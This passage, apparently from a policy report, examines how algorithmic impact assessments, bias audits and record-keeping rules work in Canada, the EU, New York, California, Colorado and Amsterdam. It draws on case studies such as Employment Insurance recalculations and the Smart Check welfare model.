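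At Level III, a person must make the agency's final decisions and the head of the department must approve the system, whereas at Level II the software can make decisions alone. Better safeguards are a sensible reason to relax some requirements, but a fixed threshold gives officials a reason to look for one more point. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody, including the people affected, could still earn 67, five more than it needs for the deduction.

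The Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it also means that a department that has not found out how long a harm might last should pick the most reassuring answer. A few questions, including the one about whether the data represent the clients, offer "unsure" as an answer and require an explanation, which seems a better approach for the whole form.

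### A published example from Employment Insurance

Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit programme, provides an example of how officials answer impact assessment questions in practice. When new information arrives about an old claim, an officer recalculates the benefit. About 300,000 of these cases arise each year, and most leave the benefit unchanged. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close a case without an officer's review if the model predicted no change. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave this system a raw score of 30 and put it at Level I, the lowest level.

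Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system used personal information or connected to other IT systems (4 points each). The department chose the most reassuring option for every question about the size, length and reversibility of the effects, which together added only 7 points. Asked to justify these ratings, officials pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload into the answers on duration, on rights and freedoms, and on equality and privacy. The same text appears in three other answers. Easing officers' workload has no bearing on whether a claimant's rights are at risk.

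An earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from the same department covered a nearly identical model, built for a one-time clearance of old claims. That model scored only 27 points but was placed at Level II, presumably because that version of the form had a lower maximum. The same analyst completed both assessments, and answered "yes" in the earlier one and "no" in the later one when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. A "yes" added 3 points. The Secretariat's older scoring table, which matches the layout of the later form, gives a maximum of 126. On that scale the later system's 30 points are 24 per cent and 33 would be 26 per cent, so a "yes" would have moved it up to Level II and required an outside expert to review it. The two projects differ somewhat, and scrutiny may have faded, but the published answers do not explain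 the change.

The earlier assessment puts the chance that a recalculation changes anything at around 10 per cent, and reports that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90 per cent accuracy. An outside reviewer could have asked whether the 10 per cent covers all files or only those the model closes, which the assessment doesn't specify. If it covers all files, a rule that closed every file would also be right about 90 per cent of the time. The model could be useful if the figure covers only the files it closes.

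It does estimate that a claimant whose increase the model misses would lose C$300 at the median and C$900 on average. The department rated this loss as having little or no economic impact, and the later assessment left the figures out. If the model closed 100,000 files and 3 per cent of them belonged to people who were owed more, those 3,000 people would lose C$2.7 million in total. An assessment limited to questions about the effect on an individual can leave out a total loss of that size.

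Later revisions addressed some of these weaknesses. Since 2025 the form has included a field for the name of the assistant deputy minister in charge, whereas the Employment Insurance assessments named only the analyst. The Secretariat has also written a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of answers, according to its page on the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

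### Assessments in the EU and California

None of the other main laws uses a score like Canada's. They differ most in who must do the assessment and what happens if the result is bad.

| | Who | When | Who sees it | Does a bad result block use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | At the start of design and before production, then on a schedule | The public | No, but a higher level brings more conditions and needs more senior approval |
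| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance | Before first use, from December 2027 | The market surveillance authority; public authorities also register a summary | Not by itself |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk | Before processing starts | Usually only the organisation | If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can forbid the processing |
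| California's privacy rules | Larger businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions, among others | Before processing starts; by the end of 2027 for older processing that continues | The privacy agency gets basic facts, and the full report on request | The business is meant to restrict or stop processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits |

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system will affect and how it could harm them, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. A benefits agency must do this assessment for a model that helps decide who is eligible. The retailer with the CV-ranking tool need not, because it is a private company and hiring is not among the few private uses the rule covers.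 Its tool is still high-risk under the act, so the vendor has to manage risks during development.

The retailer will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR instead. Article 35 requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people if it leads to decisions that significantly affect them. The retailer must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and choose safeguards. It should seek applicants' views "where appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion not to consult them. An organisation that has done the GDPR assessment can use it for part of the Article 27 assessment.

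Of the four, only the GDPR involves an outside authority that can stop a system because of what the assessment found. The organisation has to consult the authority only if it concludes that its own safeguards leave a high risk, so an employer that rates the remaining risk as medium has no duty to do so. Once consulted, the authority normally has eight weeks to respond, with a possible six-week extension.

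In California, the business must review its assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Starting in April 2028, it must also file basic information with the privacy agency, and an executive must vouch for that information. The rules apply to commercial firms, so they would cover the retailer if it is large enough, but they would not cover a state benefits agency. Colorado dropped mandatory impact assessments when it replaced its 2024 act.

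The US memo M-25-21 is stricter on paper. A federal agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memo's minimum practices, which include an impact assessment, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. But the agency itself judges whether the assessment is good enough.

### How many assessments exist and how good they are

Canada has the longest record of published assessments, but there are few of them. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario and her team released a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tried. The federal portal then held 18 assessments. The difference is not a count of violations, because the directive exempts systems from before April 2020 and tools that play no part in administrative decisions, and some tools on Redden's list were pilots. As with null compliance in New York, an outsider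 cannot tell which of the remaining tools needed an assessment.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems that 42 federal departments and agencies listed in Canada's first AI register, published in November 2025. It found that 86 per cent were for internal use, and that entries contained much about technical capabilities but little about the people who operate the systems or the discretion they keep. The label "internal" can mislead, since only officials handle the output of the Employment Insurance model, yet it determines whether a claimant's file gets a second look. The fields that the researchers list cover data sources, vendors and privacy records, but not whether the department completed an impact assessment. Adding that field would let anyone count the missing assessments.

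The *Globe and Mail* reported in 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used two companies' AI tools to screen candidates for executive jobs without completing the required assessment.

The published assessments can also leave out what matters most to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas by risk. It compares the immigration department's assessment, and a peer review by the National Research Council, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents described safeguards and limited effects, while applicants wrote about months of waiting and unexplained refusals, and compared cases to work out the likely criteria. Reddit users are not typical of all applicants, and their posts cannot show that the sorting system caused a particular delay. But the study identifies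 a gap in the assessment form, which concentrates on the effects of the decision even though waiting for it is a separate harm and sorting applications affects who waits.

Dutch auditors have inspected government systems directly, so their findings carry more weight than a reading of public documents. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by public bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements for governance, privacy, data quality and security. The nine were not a random sample. In its 2024 survey of AI systems, organisations reported that they had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. The true share may be higher, since organisations have little reason to overstate it.

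Courts occasionally examine an assessment's content too. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had not properly assessed the privacy risks of live facial recognition, as required by a British law similar to the GDPR. The force had assumed in its assessment that scanning people's faces in public did not infringe their right to privacy, and the court held that it did. The error was easy to spot, but nobody with authority read the document until a local resident, Ed Bridges, sued, and by then the force had used the technology dozens of times.

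### Who decides what counts as an impact

The main objection to all these schemes is that the organisation assesses itself. Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues argued in *Assembling Accountability* (2021) that an "impact" is a stand-in for a harm, something an assessor can name and measure, and that whoever chooses the stand-ins decides which harms the organisation will answer for. The benefits agency might count wrong debts, which are in its database, and ignore a real harm that is not, the anxiety of 300 people a month who open a letter about an investigation. They therefore wanted affected communities to have a say in what an assessment measures, and an independent forum that could demand changes.

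Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies tend to absorb a flexible legal duty into their existing routines, which put avoiding liability and finishing on time first. The assessment then becomes another form to complete. Selbst still supported requiring assessments because they record what the people building a system knew and decided. He thought this record could help regulators write better rules later, even if assessments did little to change how the builders worked.

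Canada's form partly answers the objection from Moss and colleagues, because a central office writes the questions and a department cannot simply leave out rights or economic interests. Departments still have considerable discretion, however. In the Employment Insurance case, the department rated a possible loss of hundreds of dollars as negligible, and one unexplained change of answer was enough to avoid peer review. In the visa study, the weakness was in the central office's own questions, which missed the harm that applicants talked about.

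Defenders of self-assessment reply that it improves design even if nobody outside reads the result. An engineer who has to write down what happens to a wrongly flagged claimant may add an appeal button. This is plausible, and a little evidence supports it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a study in which 38 students at a US university played roles such as product manager and completed one of three real assessment forms, including Canada's, for an imaginary generative AI system. Afterwards, some saw more risks in the system or thought that AI experts had more responsibility for preventing harm. They also criticized the forms and doubted that they would prevent harm. Because the participants were students in an ethics course, with no launch date to meet, their changes of opinion are weak evidence that the forms would change a real product.

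The Employment Insurance documents are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the questionnaire led the department to add a safeguard. The later assessment describes random manual checks of claims that the model marks as unchanged, which the earlier one does not mention, but the department might have added these checks anyway for a model it planned to keep using.

Canada could learn how systems change between design and production with little extra work. Departments already complete the impact assessment form at the start of design and again before production, and comparing the two versions would show whether a team had dropped a variable, consulted a group or added a human check. Only the final version has to be public. The Treasury Board Secretariat could publish both, or study a sample of pairs itself, and interview the teams about why they made each change. The same comparison would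 work for later updates, since a significant modification also calls for a new assessment.

Amsterdam is a harder test of early assessment because the city did far more than fill in a form. It developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, studied the risks, hired outside consultants and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the council objected to the whole idea. The city adjusted the model to reduce bias and tried it on real applications in 2023. The trial revealed a new pattern of bias, and the model did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The preparation probably made it easier to stop, since the city had agreed in advance to look for these faults. But the council's objections had not stopped the project, and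 the decisive evidence came from running the model on real cases.

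## Testing for error and discrimination before release

An impact assessment consists largely of predictions, which an organisation tests before release by running the system on past or trial cases. Testers usually check how accurate the system is on the deployer's own cases, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and how often it selects people from each group. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

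### What each test can miss

A model's accuracy depends on the cases as much as on the software. Suppose a vendor tests a model for the benefits agency on 1,000 old claims, half of them wrong. The model flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 20 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 400 wrong claims and 100 correct ones, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 80 per cent. The agency then runs the model on 1,000 ordinary claims, of which only 70 are wrong. With the same error rates, the model flags 56 wrong claims and 186 correct ones, and its precision falls to 23 per cent. The vendor reported its result honestly, but the agency could learn very little from it about how many people it would investigate needlessly. It could estimate that number only by testing the model on its own recent claims.

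Even a local test needs ground truth, which organisations often have for only some of their cases. The retailer can check how well the people it hired are doing, but it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The agency is better placed because it can investigate a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag. If testers instead treat past decisions as the correct answers, a model that has learned the prejudices of earlier recruiters or investigators will score well for copying them.

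To compare error rates between groups, testers need to know the correct outcome in each case and each person's sex, ethnicity or nationality. Many organisations do not collect these personal details. Which group the system appears to treat worse can also depend on which error rate testers use.

Selection rates are much easier to compare, since the tester needs to know only who applied, who was selected and which group each person belongs to. But they don't measure whether the system chose the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would select men and women at nearly the same rate, but it would not help the employer find suitable applicants.

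### New York's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) relies on selection rates. An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The duty falls on the employer, although the vendor may hire the auditor and share the results with its customers.

The audit compares sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women and Black men. It does not have to consider age or disability. The research institute Data & Society argued in its comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that the required categories should be a minimum and that the city should consider adding others over time.

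If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

A ratio of 0.8 is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. If 39 women were selected, the ratio would be 0.78, which federal agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8, or accept an employer's justification for a lower one.

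The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data if they justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

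Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the audit in the careers section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity was unknown, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also add the date it began using the tool.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Discrimination law still applies, but a separate city agency enforces it. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds set in advance, but it mostly lets them choose those thresholds.

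### Applicants of unknown sex

The audit must report how many applicants are of unknown sex or ethnicity, but it leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose another 40 people apply without stating their sex, and the tool selects 10 of them. The published ratio would still be 0.8, whatever their sex.

| Who the 40 people were | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
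| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 60 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 0.93 |
| 20 of each, with 5 selected from each | 55 of 120 | 45 of 120 | 0.82 |
| 10 selected men and 30 rejected women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 130 | 0.56 |

The even split is more plausible than the extremes, and it hardly changes the result. But the tool selected only a quarter of the people who did not state their sex, a lower rate than for either known group, and an auditor should investigate why. The city does not allow auditors to guess people's missing sex or ethnicity, for instance with software that infers it from names.

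### What 116 published audits contained

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of these audits. The team came from three universities and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules on hiring software. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies.

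The researchers found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants. This is another case of null compliance, since employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

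Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16 per cent used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not tell which the other 9 per cent used. The city has set no standards for test data. One audit used a random-number function to generate scores for fictional applicants, and the test data in another produced equal selection rates for every group, so their results don't show how the tools treat real people.

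Audits based on real records can also mislead, because auditors may pool records from several employers and different kinds of job. Suppose the retailer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. Other employers using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled audit shows 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women selected, a ratio of 0.96, and the retailer may publish that figure as its own. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the clothing chain Burlington, the bank Citizens and the drug company Pfizer, all for tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share some of the same results. Readers usually could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

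Gerchick and colleagues also object to using the median as the dividing line for tools that give scores, because employers set their own cut-offs. If 250 men and 250 women apply to the retailer and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. If 15 of those are from men and 5 are from women, the ratio at the cut-off used to reject applicants is 0.33.

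Sex or ethnicity was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Employers need not report how many of the applicants with missing data the tool selected, so the researchers calculated what would happen if all of them belonged to one group and the tool had selected either none or all of them. In the example with 40 unknown applicants, the women's selection rate would lie between 40 of 140 and 80 of 140, and their ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. On this basis, 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to come from a single group. If they have the same mix as the known applicants, the share falls to 28 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools fall below 0.8, because both show only what is possible given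 the missing data.

In the published results, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Very few ratios were that low in the earlier New York study, but the two findings are compatible because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and is counted if just one is low. All the low ratios involved ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, rather than sex alone. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some may be due to small numbers.

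Companies sometimes claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, but clients whose tools failed may also have chosen not to publish their reports.

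Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws:

- keep all audits in one public collection, and at a standard address on each employer's website;
- preserve old audits when new ones appear;
- publish results in a standard, machine-readable format, with the tool's version and dates;
- cover more groups, such as disabled, pregnant and older applicants;
- give auditors greater access to the system;
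- report results for people of unknown sex or ethnicity, and show how they could change the ratios;
- explain how data were pooled, and measure disparities at the cut-offs employers use;
- set guidelines for an auditor's overall verdict;
- disclose who in the organisation reviews the audit and acts on it;
- attach clear penalties, and require employers to register an audit before they use a tool.

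A public collection of audits would be cheap and would have saved the researchers most of their searching, but it would mainly make weak audits easier to find. The public would learn more if audits measured each employer's own applicants at its own cut-off. Employers have the most reason to resist this change because it would produce evidence about their own hiring.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, far more thoroughly than New York requires, and the team knew the city would cancel the project if they found bias they could not correct. The model was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, where caseworkers decide which ones to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share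 of them finding errors.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that staff had applied this label subjectively.

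The city did not give the model applicants' nationality, but it used nationality to test the results. These are the figures for the first version of the model, converted to rates per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not need investigating | 26% | 44% |

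Three of these measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Amsterdam chose to equalise the number wrongly flagged per 1,000 people in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have made every measure equal. In these data, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating. Suppose the city had achieved its aim, with 150 of every 1,000 applicants wrongly flagged in each group. Among applicants who did not need investigating, a Dutch applicant would have had a 28 per cent chance of being flagged (150 of 530) and a non-Dutch applicant a 37 per cent chance (150 of 403). Whenever the share of people who need investigating differs between groups, equalising one of these measures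 makes the other unequal.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. By contrast, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

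The team then changed how much each training case counted. Cases involving applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less if they had been labelled worthy of investigation and for more if they had not, and the team did the reverse for Western nationalities. This weakened the patterns that had led the model to associate non-Western applicants with errors, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared in the test data. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces the main article from the joint press investigation.

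In the 2023 pilot, the corrected model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and investigators were about as likely as before to find a real problem. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The journalists' analysis found that applicants with children also fared worse, a disparity the city had not checked for.

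There are conflicting accounts of the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier applications, and a change in who was applying could explain part of the difference.

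There were probably too many investigations because the model had learned from data in which errors were far too common. The score that triggered a flag was therefore too low for ordinary applications, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. An excess of 22 per cent would mean about 98 women, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. The example shows why the project's manager, Paul de Koning, could reasonably ask for another 12 months of testing.

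The city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, although the city's own test had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the choice "a bit like no decision". The register lists the model as out of use, but the entry still contains the pre-pilot claims that the model was fairer and more accurate than staff.

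A New York-style audit would have caught only some of these faults. The first model passed 65 per cent of Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of non-Dutch applicants without a flag, an impact ratio of 0.72 if passing counts as the favourable result. But New York's categories do not include nationality, and selection rates could not have shown that the model was no better at finding errors than the people it was meant to replace.

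Some critics would have opposed the project even if it had been better tested. The council representing benefit recipients argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. In May 2026 a Dutch state advisory body urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

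### The dispute over auditors

New York's rules disqualify auditors who helped build, sell or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and normally does. Almost all the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues could compare with a 2023 report came from the same auditor as the year before, so an auditor that displeases its client risks losing yearly business. The city does not license auditors or keep an approved list.

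Companies also pay their financial auditors, and few people think this makes company accounts worthless. But financial auditors work to detailed standards and can lose their licence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that training and accreditation for AI auditors are still at an early stage. A city could weaken the commercial tie between employers and auditors by collecting a fee from employers and assigning the auditor itself, but it would first need enough qualified auditors.

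Independent auditors may also see very little of a system, while company staff can see the data and code but have a conflict of interest. Kim and colleagues propose that outsiders interview everyone involved and examine how the organisation built the system, as well as its results. In Robodebt's case, a reviewer with those powers might have asked for the legal advice, which comparing selection rates would not have uncovered. Kim and colleagues have tried their method on two systems, one that tags business documents and one that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. This evidence suggests the method is usable but doesn't show that it prevents harm.

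Amsterdam gave outsiders access in another way. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier case of this. The journalists had to trust the city's figures. These largely matched the city's internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. A regulator could require the same arrangement and send an inspector to watch the tests run.

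A published impact ratio is of doubtful use to an applicant. In 62 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, they could not identify which job the employer used the tool for, and in 86 per cent they could not find when the employer had started using it. A woman rejected by the retailer may read a ratio of 0.96 that was calculated mostly from other companies' applicants, at a cut-off nobody used. Even an accurate ratio for the retailer's own applicants would describe her group, so she could not learn from it whether the tool had misjudged her CV.

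The legal meaning of such numbers is also uncertain outside the United States. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, found that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

The better reason to publish the figures is that lawyers, journalists and regulators can use them even if applicants cannot. A ratio of 0.6 for a particular job gives them a reason to demand the underlying records.

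## Keeping records and dividing duties between developer and deployer

A lawyer investigating a suspicious impact ratio can obtain only the records that someone chose to keep. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system, which show what it did in each case, from records *about* it, which show how people commissioned, built and tested it. When the developer and the deployer are separate organisations, each usually has only some of these records.

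### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the benefits agency flags a claim in March 2026, and a year later the claimant asks why investigators picked her. By then the vendor has updated the model, the tax office has corrected her earnings and the agency has changed its threshold. The agency can answer properly only if it saved a record like this one at the time.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 48213, scored on 3 March 2026 at 09:14 |
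| Model version | 3.2 |
| Inputs, as they stood that day | Earnings declared by claimant: $900 a month. Earnings reported to tax office: $1,800 a month, from two employers |
| Output | Score of 0.67 |
| Threshold | 0.64, approved by the head of claims on 12 January |
| Automatic action | Sent to an investigator; payments continued |
| Reason given to the claimant | "Your reported earnings are higher than those you declared" (letter of 5 March) |
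| Human action | Investigator checked payslips and found that the two employers were one firm under an old and a new name; closed on 19 March with no debt |

The same claim would have passed in December, before the agency lowered the threshold from 0.70 in January to give its investigators enough work.

To find the cause, a reviewer reruns version 3.2 on the saved inputs and gets 0.67, then enters the correct earnings and gets 0.41. The flag therefore came from a failure to match employers' names, a fault Robodebt also had. She can search the year's 6,000 flagged claims for others in which two employers share a tax number. If the agency had saved only a link to the claimant's file, the rerun would have used the corrected earnings and nobody could have explained the flag.

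A version number helps only if someone keeps that version working, along with the code that prepares its data. A vendor that hosts software for many customers may replace the old version for all of them overnight. The agency should also keep the scores of the 4,500 claims a month that it does not flag, because without them it cannot later work out what a different threshold would have done. These records are short and cheap to store. Privacy is the greater concern because they contain people's earnings, so the agency also needs a date for deleting them, such as the end of the appeal period.

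### How staff respond to record-keeping

The system can record the model's score and version automatically, but investigators have to write their own entries, and having to do so can change how they work. Chappidi and colleagues call this "accountability capture". They borrow the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. An organisation breaks an activity into units, decides how the units fit together, gets staff to work in that pattern, and collects and analyses the data. For example, an investigator whose form lists four reasons for closing a case may start to see cases as falling into four types.

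To find evidence of this, the researchers recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They then surveyed 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

| Answer | Share of the 100 participants |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
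| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| The organisation must record things it would prefer not to | 16% |

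Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful about documentation. Others described staff who became less active or felt watched, and one had seen people make "mass changes to information" to meet their targets, then undo the changes after the audit.

The survey shows that these reactions occur, but not how common they are. The participants were volunteers speaking for their employers, and many of the systems were not involved in decisions about people. Most organisations also kept records mainly for their own purposes, so the results do not isolate the effect of a legal duty.

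The findings could still help the agency design its form. If investigators must explain dismissing a flag but not upholding it, upholding it is quicker. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that incentive, and a log that preserves earlier entries would show any changes made before an audit. Chappidi and colleagues also suggest policies to stop organisations using the records to watch their staff. Such policies are harder to apply here because reviewers need to be able to identify an investigator who upholds every flag within 20 seconds.

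### What the EU and Colorado require

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's SB 26-189 both require developers to produce documentation. Most of the EU documentation is for regulators, while Colorado's is for deployers.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for hiring, credit and benefits) | Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's documentation | A technical file on design, data and testing, which authorities can request; instructions for deployers | For deployers: intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review |
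| Test results | In the technical file; the instructions give accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Only if they reveal a known limitation or risk |
| Logs | The system must record events automatically | No specific duty |
| Updates | The developer keeps the file up to date | The developer tells deployers about material updates within a reasonable time |
| Retention | Technical file: 10 years after the system goes on the market; logs: at least six months | Three years |

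Neither law guarantees that the record of claim 48213 would still exist a year later. The AI Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but it specifies their contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An organisation that kept its logs for only six months could delete the evidence before the claimant asked her question.

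In Colorado, deployers must keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act. The Colorado General Assembly gave version numbers and lists of changes as examples but did not mention inputs or scores. California's employment rules are more demanding and require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Colorado's three-year period also starts at different times for the developer and the deployer. The developer's runs from the creation of each record, and the deployer's from the date of each decision. If the vendor of the CV-ranking tool documents version 3.2 in January 2027, it may delete that document in January 2030. If the retailer is still using version 3.2 to make decisions in December 2029, it must keep its own records of them until December 2032. The retailer should therefore save its own copy of the vendor's documents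 when they arrive.

Colorado requires developers to disclose only the limitations they know about. A developer that has never compared how its tool treats older and younger applicants has no known age disparity to report, while one that tests carefully has more unfavorable findings to disclose. The EU avoids some of this problem by requiring testing as well as disclosure.

### The deployer has the duty and the developer has the model

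New York City's audit duty applies to employers, not vendors. The city can enforce this duty more easily against an employer with an office in Manhattan than against a software company abroad. But the employer then has to answer for a product that someone else built and may also host.

The retailer could calculate impact ratios without much help, provided it can export its applicants' scores. Suppose it finds a ratio of 0.6 for women. To learn why, it needs to know which features of a CV lower the score and what data the vendor used for training. The law does not require the vendor to answer these questions, and only the vendor can change the model. The retailer can complain, lower the score's weight or stop using the tool, which may mean replacing a whole recruitment package.

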